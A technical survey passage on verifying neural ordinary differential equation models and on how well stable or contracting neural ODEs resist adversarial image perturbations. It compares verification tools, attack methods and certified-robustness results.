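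The 2020 paper is theoretical, but its successor, GoTube (2022), is a working tool. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to monitor a learned controller, GoTube estimates the stretching factor λ statistically. SLR instead computes a guaranteed upper bound on λ, so GoTube's guarantee, unlike SLR's, also depends on how reliable the estimate is.

### Proofs about the exact flow

NNVODE, a tool by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, gives deterministic guarantees. It handles models that mix ordinary layers with neural ODE blocks, passing a set of possible values through each part in turn. It uses star sets for ordinary layers and linear ODE blocks. For nonlinear ODE blocks, it calls CORA, a general tool for differential equations, which uses zonotopes. NNVODE later became part of the larger tool NNV 2.0 (2023).

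In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared NNVODE with GoTube and JuliaReach, another general tool for differential equations. The table shows running times in seconds for three nonlinear models:

| Model | Dimensions | T | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 2 | 10 | 106 | 59 | 47 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 10 | 140 | 28 | 7.5 |
| Cart and pole with controller | 12 | 2 | 3,066 | 36 | 835 |

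JuliaReach also gave the tightest bounds on these models, and GoTube usually gave the loosest. These results don't support Gruenbacher and colleagues' argument that the wrapping effect makes deterministic methods unusable in practice. GoTube may do better over longer time spans, as wrapping accumulates. The comparison is rough, because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only about three to five settings for each tool.

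Nonlinearity affects computing time more than model size does. One test involved a car that had to keep a safe distance from the one ahead, and used the same controller with two learned models of the cars' motion. The tool took 0.86 seconds with the linear model and 999 seconds with the nonlinear one. Extra dimensions also add computing time in nonlinear models. In a model of a damped oscillator, adding two dimensions of the kind described in the section on continuity raised the fastest method's time from 34 to 441 seconds. The other three methods did not finish within two hours.

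### Bounds on the solver

These tools bound the exact flow, but a deployed model runs a numerical solver. If the solver takes fixed steps, the computation is equivalent to an ordinary deep network, so a verifier for ordinary networks can handle it. Adaptive solvers are harder to verify because the step length depends on the input, so a set of inputs can lead to infinitely many sequences of steps.

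*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem with a tool called GAINS. After each step, the solver can only multiply the step length by a fixed factor such as 2, keep it, or divide it by that factor. A set of inputs then leads to a finite number of step sequences, although the number grows exponentially with T.

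GAINS reduces the work by merging sequences of solver steps. Suppose T = 1 and the first step has length ½. If the bounds on the solver's error estimate don't settle whether the step is accurate enough, GAINS follows both possibilities. Either the solver accepts the step and moves to time ½, or it rejects it and tries again from time 0 with length ¼. Two quarter-steps can also reach time ½ with a next step of length ½. GAINS then merges the two sets of possible states into one and continues from that set. As a result, the number of solver steps it has to analyse grows only slightly faster than T².

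Zeqiri and colleagues also train models on the resulting bounds, so that the models become easier to verify. On MNIST, they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a much larger set than the one FI-ODE certified, where 0.1 limited the Euclidean size of the whole change. The results are from 2023:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
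|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% |
| On GAINS bounds | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |

Training on attacked images gave the highest accuracy under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the correct answers. Training on the output bounds lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points and allowed the verifier to certify most of the correct answers.

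The method also worked on hospital measurements, where the model predicted a patient's values without data from the preceding 24 hours. Most inputs were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a prediction counted as certified if no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs could raise its error by more than about 10%. Training on the bounds increased the certified share from zero to 89%, while the average error rose from 0.512 to 0.537.

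Zeqiri and colleagues criticise earlier tools for ignoring the solver. In their tests on a model with standard training, small changes to an image altered the solver's sequence of steps for 99% of images. A proof for one sequence therefore doesn't cover nearby inputs that produce another, though a different sequence may give the same answer. If the solver's error is small and has a proven bound, a proof about the exact flow can still cover the program.

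### TNODEV: splitting the inputs

Most tools for neural ODEs compute one set of outputs and stop, even if it is too loose to prove anything. TNODEV, which Sayed and colleagues released in June 2026, splits the inputs and tries again:

1. Run the model from the corners and centre of the input box and from random points. If any output is unsafe, return that input as a counterexample.
2. Compute a box around all outputs, using mixed monotonicity (see the section on order preservation).
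3. If the output box lies within the safe set, the inputs are proved safe. Otherwise, cut the input box in half along one dimension and repeat step 2 for each half.
4. Return "safe" when every piece has passed, or "unknown" if the limit on time or iterations runs out.

The choice of which dimension to cut matters, and TNODEV has three rules for making it. The simplest cuts the longest side. The sensitivity rule multiplies each side by the largest absolute value in the corresponding column of the Jacobian bounds, and cuts the side with the largest product. The gradient rule shifts the input box slightly along each dimension in turn, recomputes the output box, and cuts along the dimension whose shift changed the output box's size most.

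The table shows the number of boxes TNODEV had to check, which the paper calls iterations, and the total time:

| Benchmark | Dimensions | Longest side | Sensitivity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 31 (6.8 s) | 29 (6.5 s) | unknown |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 5 (16 s) | 3 (11 s) | 11 (47 s) |
| Fixed-point attractor | 5 | 17 (54 s) | 9 (35 s) | 3 (54 s) |
| Car following, linear | 8 | 15 (4.8 min) | 7 (2.7 min) | unknown |
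| Car following, nonlinear | 8 | 41 (20 min) | 37 (30 min) | unknown |
| Cart and pole | 12 | 2,037 (2.7 min) | 63 (56 s) | unknown |

The sensitivity rule did best overall. On the cart and pole, it needed about 1/32 as many boxes as cutting the longest side, but still took about a third as long. The inputs in this test varied by only 0.0001 in either direction, so the result gives little evidence about larger sets in 12 dimensions.

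A weakness of the sensitivity rule is that a coordinate that decays quickly has a large Jacobian entry even though it hardly affects the output. For example, suppose dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −10x₂, and the starting set is a square. The rule would cut x₂ into 16 pieces before it first cut x₁, but differences in x₂ almost vanish by T = 1.

The gradient rule needs an extra output box for every dimension, which is slow in high dimensions. But it also failed in two dimensions, on the linear spiral. This is probably because it measures the effect of moving the input box, while cutting shrinks the box. In a linear model, moving the input box doesn't change the size of the output box, so the rule has nothing to base its choice on.

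Splitting works best if each output box is quick to compute. For a single box on the nonlinear spiral, TNODEV took 0.30 seconds, NNV 2.0 took 4.2 seconds and CORA took 25 seconds. TNODEV was 14 times faster than NNV 2.0, but its bounds were four times looser. On the fixed-point attractor, it was seven times faster than NNV 2.0, and its bounds were slightly tighter.

A proof with TNODEV probably takes longer than these times suggest. The complete proof for the nonlinear spiral required checking three boxes and took 10.8 seconds, or 3.6 seconds per box. The difference may come from the time CORA takes to compute the reachable tube. A slower tool with tighter bounds might prove the same property without splitting.

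### The MNIST test

Sayed and colleagues also compared TNODEV with NNV 2.0 on two digit classifiers whose ODE blocks have 676 and 1,690 dimensions. Every pixel could change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives TNODEV's results in its faster mode:

| ODE dimensions | Tool | Images verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | NNV 2.0 | 49 of 50 | 10.8 s |
| 676 | TNODEV | 29 of 50 | 2.2 s |
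| 1,690 | NNV 2.0 | 50 of 50 | 166 s |
| 1,690 | TNODEV | 30 of 50 | 0.83 s |

TNODEV was 200 times faster on the larger model but verified far fewer images. When the permitted change was doubled to 1/255, it verified one of 50 images on each model. In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used star sets to verify 48 of 50 images on one model and all 50 on the other, with the same permitted change.

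Neither tool split the inputs in this test, and TNODEV didn't use its usual method. Sayed and colleagues tried mixed monotonicity on these models. It verified no images when all pixels could change, and a proof took about 26 minutes when only one pixel could change.

This replacement is possible because both ODE blocks are linear. The solution of dx/dt = Ax + b at time T is Mx(0) + c, where the matrix exponential gives M and c directly. TNODEV computes the smallest box around the result in one step, so it avoids the repeated wrapping described above. NNV 2.0 handles the other layers.

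A box still loses some precision because, unlike a star set, it discards the relationships between coordinates. In the classifiers, the total width of the box after the ODE block was about seven to eight times that of the box before it.

This test also doesn't show that a tool can handle a nonlinear flow in 1,690 dimensions. In both classifiers, the linear ODE block comes directly before a linear output layer, so a single linear layer with different weights could replace the two. Verifying these classifiers therefore shows that a tool can handle large linear maps.

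### What limits the size

In these tests of nonlinear models, the deterministic tools for the exact flow handled at most 12 dimensions. GAINS computed bounds involving up to 512 dimensions, but it certified only models that it had trained for this purpose. It allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, about 50 times as much as in the TNODEV test. For anyone who can still retrain a model, the training method probably matters more than the verifier.

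Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a neural ODE's numerical solution enters a given region within a given number of steps. It proves that this problem is NP-complete for models with only five dimensions and a piecewise linear vector field, when the running time is measured against the number of steps. Every known method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve the problem for every model. The paper suggests that this explains why verifiers slow down as T increases. It may be part of the reason, but the theorem concerns specially constructed models, and the wrapping effect can make bounds useless even for easy models.

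Tools released since June 2026 haven't yet changed this. *NNV3*, the successor to NNV 2.0, still supports neural ODEs, but its experiments cover other kinds of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes NNV as first searching for counterexamples and then trying increasingly tight methods. TNODEV's approach is similar, except that it splits the inputs instead of tightening the calculation.

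Tumlin and colleagues also add a statistical mode for networks that are too large for a proof. It trains a simpler model to imitate the network and measures the simpler model's error on 9,230 further samples. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way have outputs within the computed set. The computing time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so the method could suit large neural ODEs. But even when the statistical guarantee holds, up to one input in 1,000 may have an output outside the set, whereas a successful run of SLR covers every input in the ball. This matters for security because an attacker would look for the inputs that the guarantee leaves out.

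Contraction can keep the guarantee deterministic in higher dimensions. Gruenbacher and colleagues list PIRK, a tool that combines simulation with contraction bounds and has no wrapping effect. As in the example at the start of this section, the user needs only one accurate run and a proven contraction rate, and the bound gets tighter as T grows. But a model trained in the standard way will often fail the tests for contraction.

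## Do stable or contracting neural ODEs resist adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Some of the tools in earlier sections can prove that no small change alters the answer, but most papers on the robustness of neural ODEs run attacks and count how many answers stay correct. Although a successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, a failed one is weaker evidence that it is robust, because a better attack may exist.

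Most of these papers use two attacks. Both compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and change each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once by the full permitted amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, so it is usually stronger.

### Trajectories that don't cross

*On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared neural ODE classifiers with convolutional networks that had about the same number of parameters. The table shows accuracy under PGD for models trained on clean and noisy images. It counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack. ImgNet10 is a ten-class selection of photographs, and TisODE is a neural ODE variant described below.

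| Images, largest pixel change | Convolutional | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

Yan and colleagues attributed the advantage to non-crossing trajectories. In one dimension, a trajectory that starts between two others stays between them, so its output must lie between theirs. They argued that convolutional networks have no such bound.

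But the two outer trajectories can move far apart without crossing, as they do in the single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) when they start on either side of 0. The argument is even weaker in two or more dimensions, because a trajectory can go around its neighbours. Convolutional networks also have a bound, their Lipschitz constant, on how far their outputs can move.

TisODE adds a penalty on how far the state would move between time T and time 2T. If the altered input is a state that the original trajectory reaches a little later, its output is the state that the trajectory reaches a little after T, which is close to the original output if the state has almost stopped by then. But an attacker's change will rarely lie along the trajectory. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, give the example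 f = 0. No state moves, so the penalty is zero, but every change to the input remains in the output at full size.

### Stable equilibria near the class features

Kang and colleagues' method, SODEF, uses a conventional network to turn the picture into a list of features, which become the starting state of a neural ODE. Training penalises the speed at these starting states, so that they lie close to equilibria. It also pushes each diagonal entry of the Jacobian to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. If every row meets this condition at an equilibrium, all eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the equilibrium is stable. A small change to the features should then fade as the model runs.

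If the equilibria of different classes were close together, small changes could still move a state from one to another. Kang and colleagues therefore fix the read-out in advance, giving each class a direction as far as possible from the others. For ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/9.

The penalties don't guarantee stability, because they apply only at the training features and sum over the rows of the Jacobian, so one row can violate the stability condition if others compensate. Kang and colleagues also prove that the features can't all be stable equilibria if they fill an open region. The velocity would be zero throughout that region, so the Jacobian would be zero too, and nothing would pull a displaced state back.

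On CIFAR-10, SODEF had 95.0% accuracy on clean images and 55.6% under PGD, where an ordinary neural ODE had 3.2% and TisODE had 3.8%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, SODEF had 79.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, compared with 1.3% for the ordinary neural ODE.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A defence can also score well because the attack fails to find the harmful changes that exist. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found that this had happened with a defence of their own. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who developed FI-ODE.)

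Their model, SONet, is built from blocks in which antisymmetric weights make the state rotate instead of grow. A second version, SOBlock, uses such a block only as the first layer of a residual network. Under PGD with 20 steps, both seemed more robust than a residual network trained on attacked images. With 1,000 steps, only SOBlock did. Huang and colleagues then tried two other attacks. The CW attack uses gradients too, but of a different loss, based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival. SPSA uses no gradients from the model. It makes random changes to the picture and compares the resulting scores. In these CIFAR-10 tests from 2020, each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1:

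| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| SOBlock | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Residual network trained on attacked images | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

SPSA did far more damage than PGD to the two stabilised models, even though it uses less information, so PGD had missed harmful changes to their inputs. On the network in the last row, SPSA did less damage than PGD, as expected.

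Suppose, for example, that the loss is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). It rises with x apart from tiny ripples, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which is negative at about 47% of points. An attacker who follows the slope to increase the loss will therefore often move the wrong way. Comparing the loss at two points 0.1 apart always gives the right direction, because the ripples can change the difference by at most 0.02.

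Huang and colleagues attribute the misleading gradients to adaptive solvers, whose step sizes change when the image changes. During one attack on an ordinary neural ODE, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244. With an error tolerance 100 times tighter, it moved only from 0.097 to 0.094.

They tested this explanation by training versions of SOBlock with different solvers. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was between 58% and 71% with three adaptive solvers. It was zero with two fixed-step solvers, although clean accuracy was still above 92%. The ordinary neural ODE showed the same pattern.

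This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive step sizes, because the fixed-step models covered the whole time span in a single step of length 1 and so also differed from the adaptive models in the number of steps. The solver is also unlikely to be the only cause of PGD's failure, since the CW attack computes gradients through the same adaptive solver and still succeeded. Part of the problem may be the loss that PGD used, which is almost flat when a classifier is very confident. The cause is less certain than the main finding that most of the robustness measured with PGD wasn't real.

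Adaptive step sizes can't explain Yan and colleagues' results, because they used Euler's method with a fixed step size of 0.1. But their only adversarial attacks were FGSM and PGD, so other kinds of gradient masking remain possible.

### Does the objection apply to SODEF?

Kang and colleagues tested SODEF with five solvers, three of them with fixed steps, and accuracy under FGSM stayed between 68% and 71%. So adaptive steps were probably not what protected it from FGSM. Other results in the same paper still suggest that its gradients misled the stronger attacks:

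- Altered pictures made for a network without an ODE reduced SODEF's accuracy to 34%, while a direct PGD attack left it at 55.6%. A direct attack should do more damage, because it uses the model's own gradients. Kang and colleagues themselves name masked gradients as a possible reason.
- They also added SODEF to a network trained on attacked images. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks rose from 54–56% to 64–83%. Under its gradient-free attack, called Square, it rose only from 59% to 62%.
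- On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was 4% when the ODE ran until T = 6 and 79% when it ran until T = 8. A real gain is possible, but gradients also shrink as they pass back through a stable flow, so a longer run can hide them from the attacker.

The Square attack can't show that the ODE defence works on CIFAR-100, because it barely harmed the network without an ODE, which kept 84.5% accuracy. AutoAttack as a whole reduced that network's accuracy to zero. The PGD attack on CIFAR-10 was also crude, because each step was as long as the largest permitted change.

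In one experiment, however, the direct attack did more damage than transferred ones, as expected. That experiment used a simpler, linear ODE that is stable by construction. This version kept 29.2% accuracy under PGD, about half of SODEF's main reported figure.

A fair test therefore needs several kinds of attack, including a gradient-free one shown to break undefended models. Fixed solver steps, short enough that even shorter ones give the same answers, remove one source of masking. The attacker should also know the solver's settings. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which models seemed more robust when they ran with a looser error tolerance than the attacker had assumed. An attacker could remove that advantage by using the same tolerance. A certificate, such as those from FI-ODE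 or GAINS, doesn't depend on the strength of the attack because it covers every change up to the stated size.

### Contraction as a defence

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, build contraction into a model with a learned energy H:

dx/dt = (S − γI)∇H(x),

where S is antisymmetric and γ is the strength of friction. The model contracts for any weights if γ is large enough relative to the variation in H's curvature, so the method recalculates γ as the weights change.

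In a two-dimensional example with six training points, every point could move by 0.7 before the contracting model made a mistake, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary neural ODE. On MNIST, random noise with a variance of 0.05 reduced a 12-layer residual network's accuracy from 96.9% to 39.1%, but reduced the 12-layer contracting model's only from 89.8% to 85.7%. On images without noise, the contracting model was five to eight points less accurate than the residual network across the three depths tested (4, 8 and 12 layers).

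Random noise doesn't test resistance to an attacker. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so noise with standard deviation s in each pixel has a total length of about 28s. In any single direction, such as the one that most reduces the correct score, the noise typically has size s. An attacker can make a change of length 28s entirely in that direction.

The guarantee also seems unlikely to explain these results. The MNIST models used a minimum curvature of only 0.0004. If the largest curvature is about 1, the theorem requires γ to be at least 25. At γ = 25, some differences between states would shrink at a rate of only 0.01, or by about 1% over the 12 steps of length 0.1. Other differences would grow, because each Euler step would multiply them by about −1.5.

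Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, use a penalty instead and do test against attacks. For a model of the form dx/dt = σ(Wx + b), they penalise weights for which the diagonal of W doesn't sufficiently outweigh the other entries. In a convolutional layer, each diagonal entry is the centre of a small filter, so the penalty can act on the filters directly, without building the huge matrix W. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs:

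| Images | Training | Clean | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 | PGD, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98% | 91% | 63% | 36% |
| MNIST | With penalty | 98% | 95% | 86% | 66% |
| FashionMNIST | Standard | 88% | 62% | 29% | 11% |
| FashionMNIST | With penalty | 88% | 71% | 47% | 26% |

These attack results are better evidence than the noise tests. The solver took fixed steps, and direct attacks did more damage than transferred ones, reducing MNIST accuracy to 65% rather than 89% under the strongest PGD setting. Both facts are evidence against severe gradient masking, but the paper reports no gradient-free attack and no robustness certificate. The attacks were also limited to small changes in the input. GAINS proved 89% of MNIST answers correct for changes of up to 0.1, about three times the largest change in this table if both papers scale pixels from 0 to 1.

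The guaranteed contraction was also weak. With the paper's settings, a model that fully satisfied the condition would be guaranteed to shrink differences by only about 10% by T = 0.1, the end of the run. The paper's formula gives 18%, but its Jacobian condition supports only half the stated rate. The penalty may have helped mainly by changing which features the model relied on.

The orthogonal layers of Ortho-ODE, described in the section on continuity, gave no consistent benefit under attack on CIFAR-10.

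### Why shrinking the perturbation isn't enough

Zakwan and colleagues argue in both papers that a contracting model is robust because its output changes by less than its input, but contraction also brings the classes closer together. Suppose the model contracts at rate c and cT = 1, so all distances shrink to at most exp(−1), or 37%, of their original size. A change of 0.1 to the input then changes the output by at most 0.037, and two classes that start 2 apart end at most 0.74 apart. If the contraction is uniform, the distance between the classes is 20 times the size of the perturbation both before and after.

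Robustness therefore requires the gap between classes to shrink less than the perturbation does. To turn this into a certificate, let wₖ·x(T) + bₖ be the read-out's score for class k, and let g be the score of the correct class y minus the score of another class k.

1. If the final state moves by Δ, the gap changes by (w_y − wₖ)·Δ, which is at most |w_y − wₖ||Δ| in size.
2. If the flow map has Lipschitz constant K, an input change of size r moves the final state by at most Kr.
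3. So the rival can't win as long as r < g/(K|w_y − wₖ|).

The certified radius is the smallest of these limits over all rival classes. For a contracting model, K is at most exp(−cT). If the contraction is uniform and the read-out has no constant terms, g contains the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the radius.

Contraction can help if it acts mainly on directions that don't separate the classes. Suppose two classes are centred at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the read-out chooses between them by the sign of 5x₁ + x₂. This classifies both centres correctly, but a change of length 0.2, mostly in x₁, is enough to flip the answer. If a flow before the read-out leaves x₂ unchanged and shrinks x₁ to 5% of its size, the read-out depends on the input through 0.25x₁ + x₂, and flipping the answer takes a change of length 0.97. The formula above would still certify only 0.2, because the flow's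 largest stretching factor is 1 and K doesn't reflect how much x₁ shrinks.

Stable equilibria don't automatically protect against adversarial inputs either. The single unit dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) moves all positive inputs towards about 1.9 and all negative ones towards about −1.9. If the read-out uses the sign of the final state, the flow separates the final states well but leaves the class boundary at x = 0, where it would be without the flow. A negative perturbation slightly larger than 0.05 is therefore still enough to change the answer for an input of 0.05.

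Kang and colleagues' experiments with the linear ODE show how much depends on the read-out. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct PGD attacks:

| | Trainable read-out | Fixed, widely spaced read-out |
|---|---|---|
| No ODE | 2.6% | 20.5% |
| Stable linear ODE | 5.6% | 29.2% |

The fixed read-out accounts for most of the improvement in robustness. A trainable read-out can undo any shrinking by a linear ODE, so stability alone adds little.

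### Changing the weights as little as possible

De Marinis and colleagues warn that requiring contraction can greatly reduce accuracy, so they let differences grow by a limited amount. They choose δ > 0 and look for the smallest change to the weights that lowers the largest logarithmic norm, over all activation slopes, to δ. The flow map's Lipschitz constant is then at most exp(δT). An inner calculation finds the best change of a given size, and an outer one adjusts the size until the norm reaches δ. They use this calculation during training to keep the model within the limit.

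For example, the linear system from the section on contraction, with matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]], has logarithmic norm 4. The smallest change that lowers the norm to 1 subtracts 1.5 from every entry. This change acts only on the direction in which differences grow fastest, and it lowers the bound on K at T = 1 from 55 to 2.7. Subtracting 3 from both diagonal entries gives the same bound, but that only multiplies every output by exp(−3), so it can't make the classifier more robust if the read-out adapts. A smaller K is useful only if the gap g doesn't shrink with it.

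De Marinis and colleagues report that their method made classifiers more robust to attacks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A valid bound on K applies to every attack, so misleading gradients can't inflate it. But as explained in the section on contraction, the search for the worst slopes can stop too early, which would make the bound too low. The bound covers only the ODE, so certifying a change to the picture requires dividing the radius by a Lipschitz constant for the layers before the ODE.

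The certified radius may be too small to cover the usual attacks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an attack that changes each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. To cover this attack, a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74, about 12 times the 0.141 at which FI-ODE certified 42% of CIFAR-10 images.
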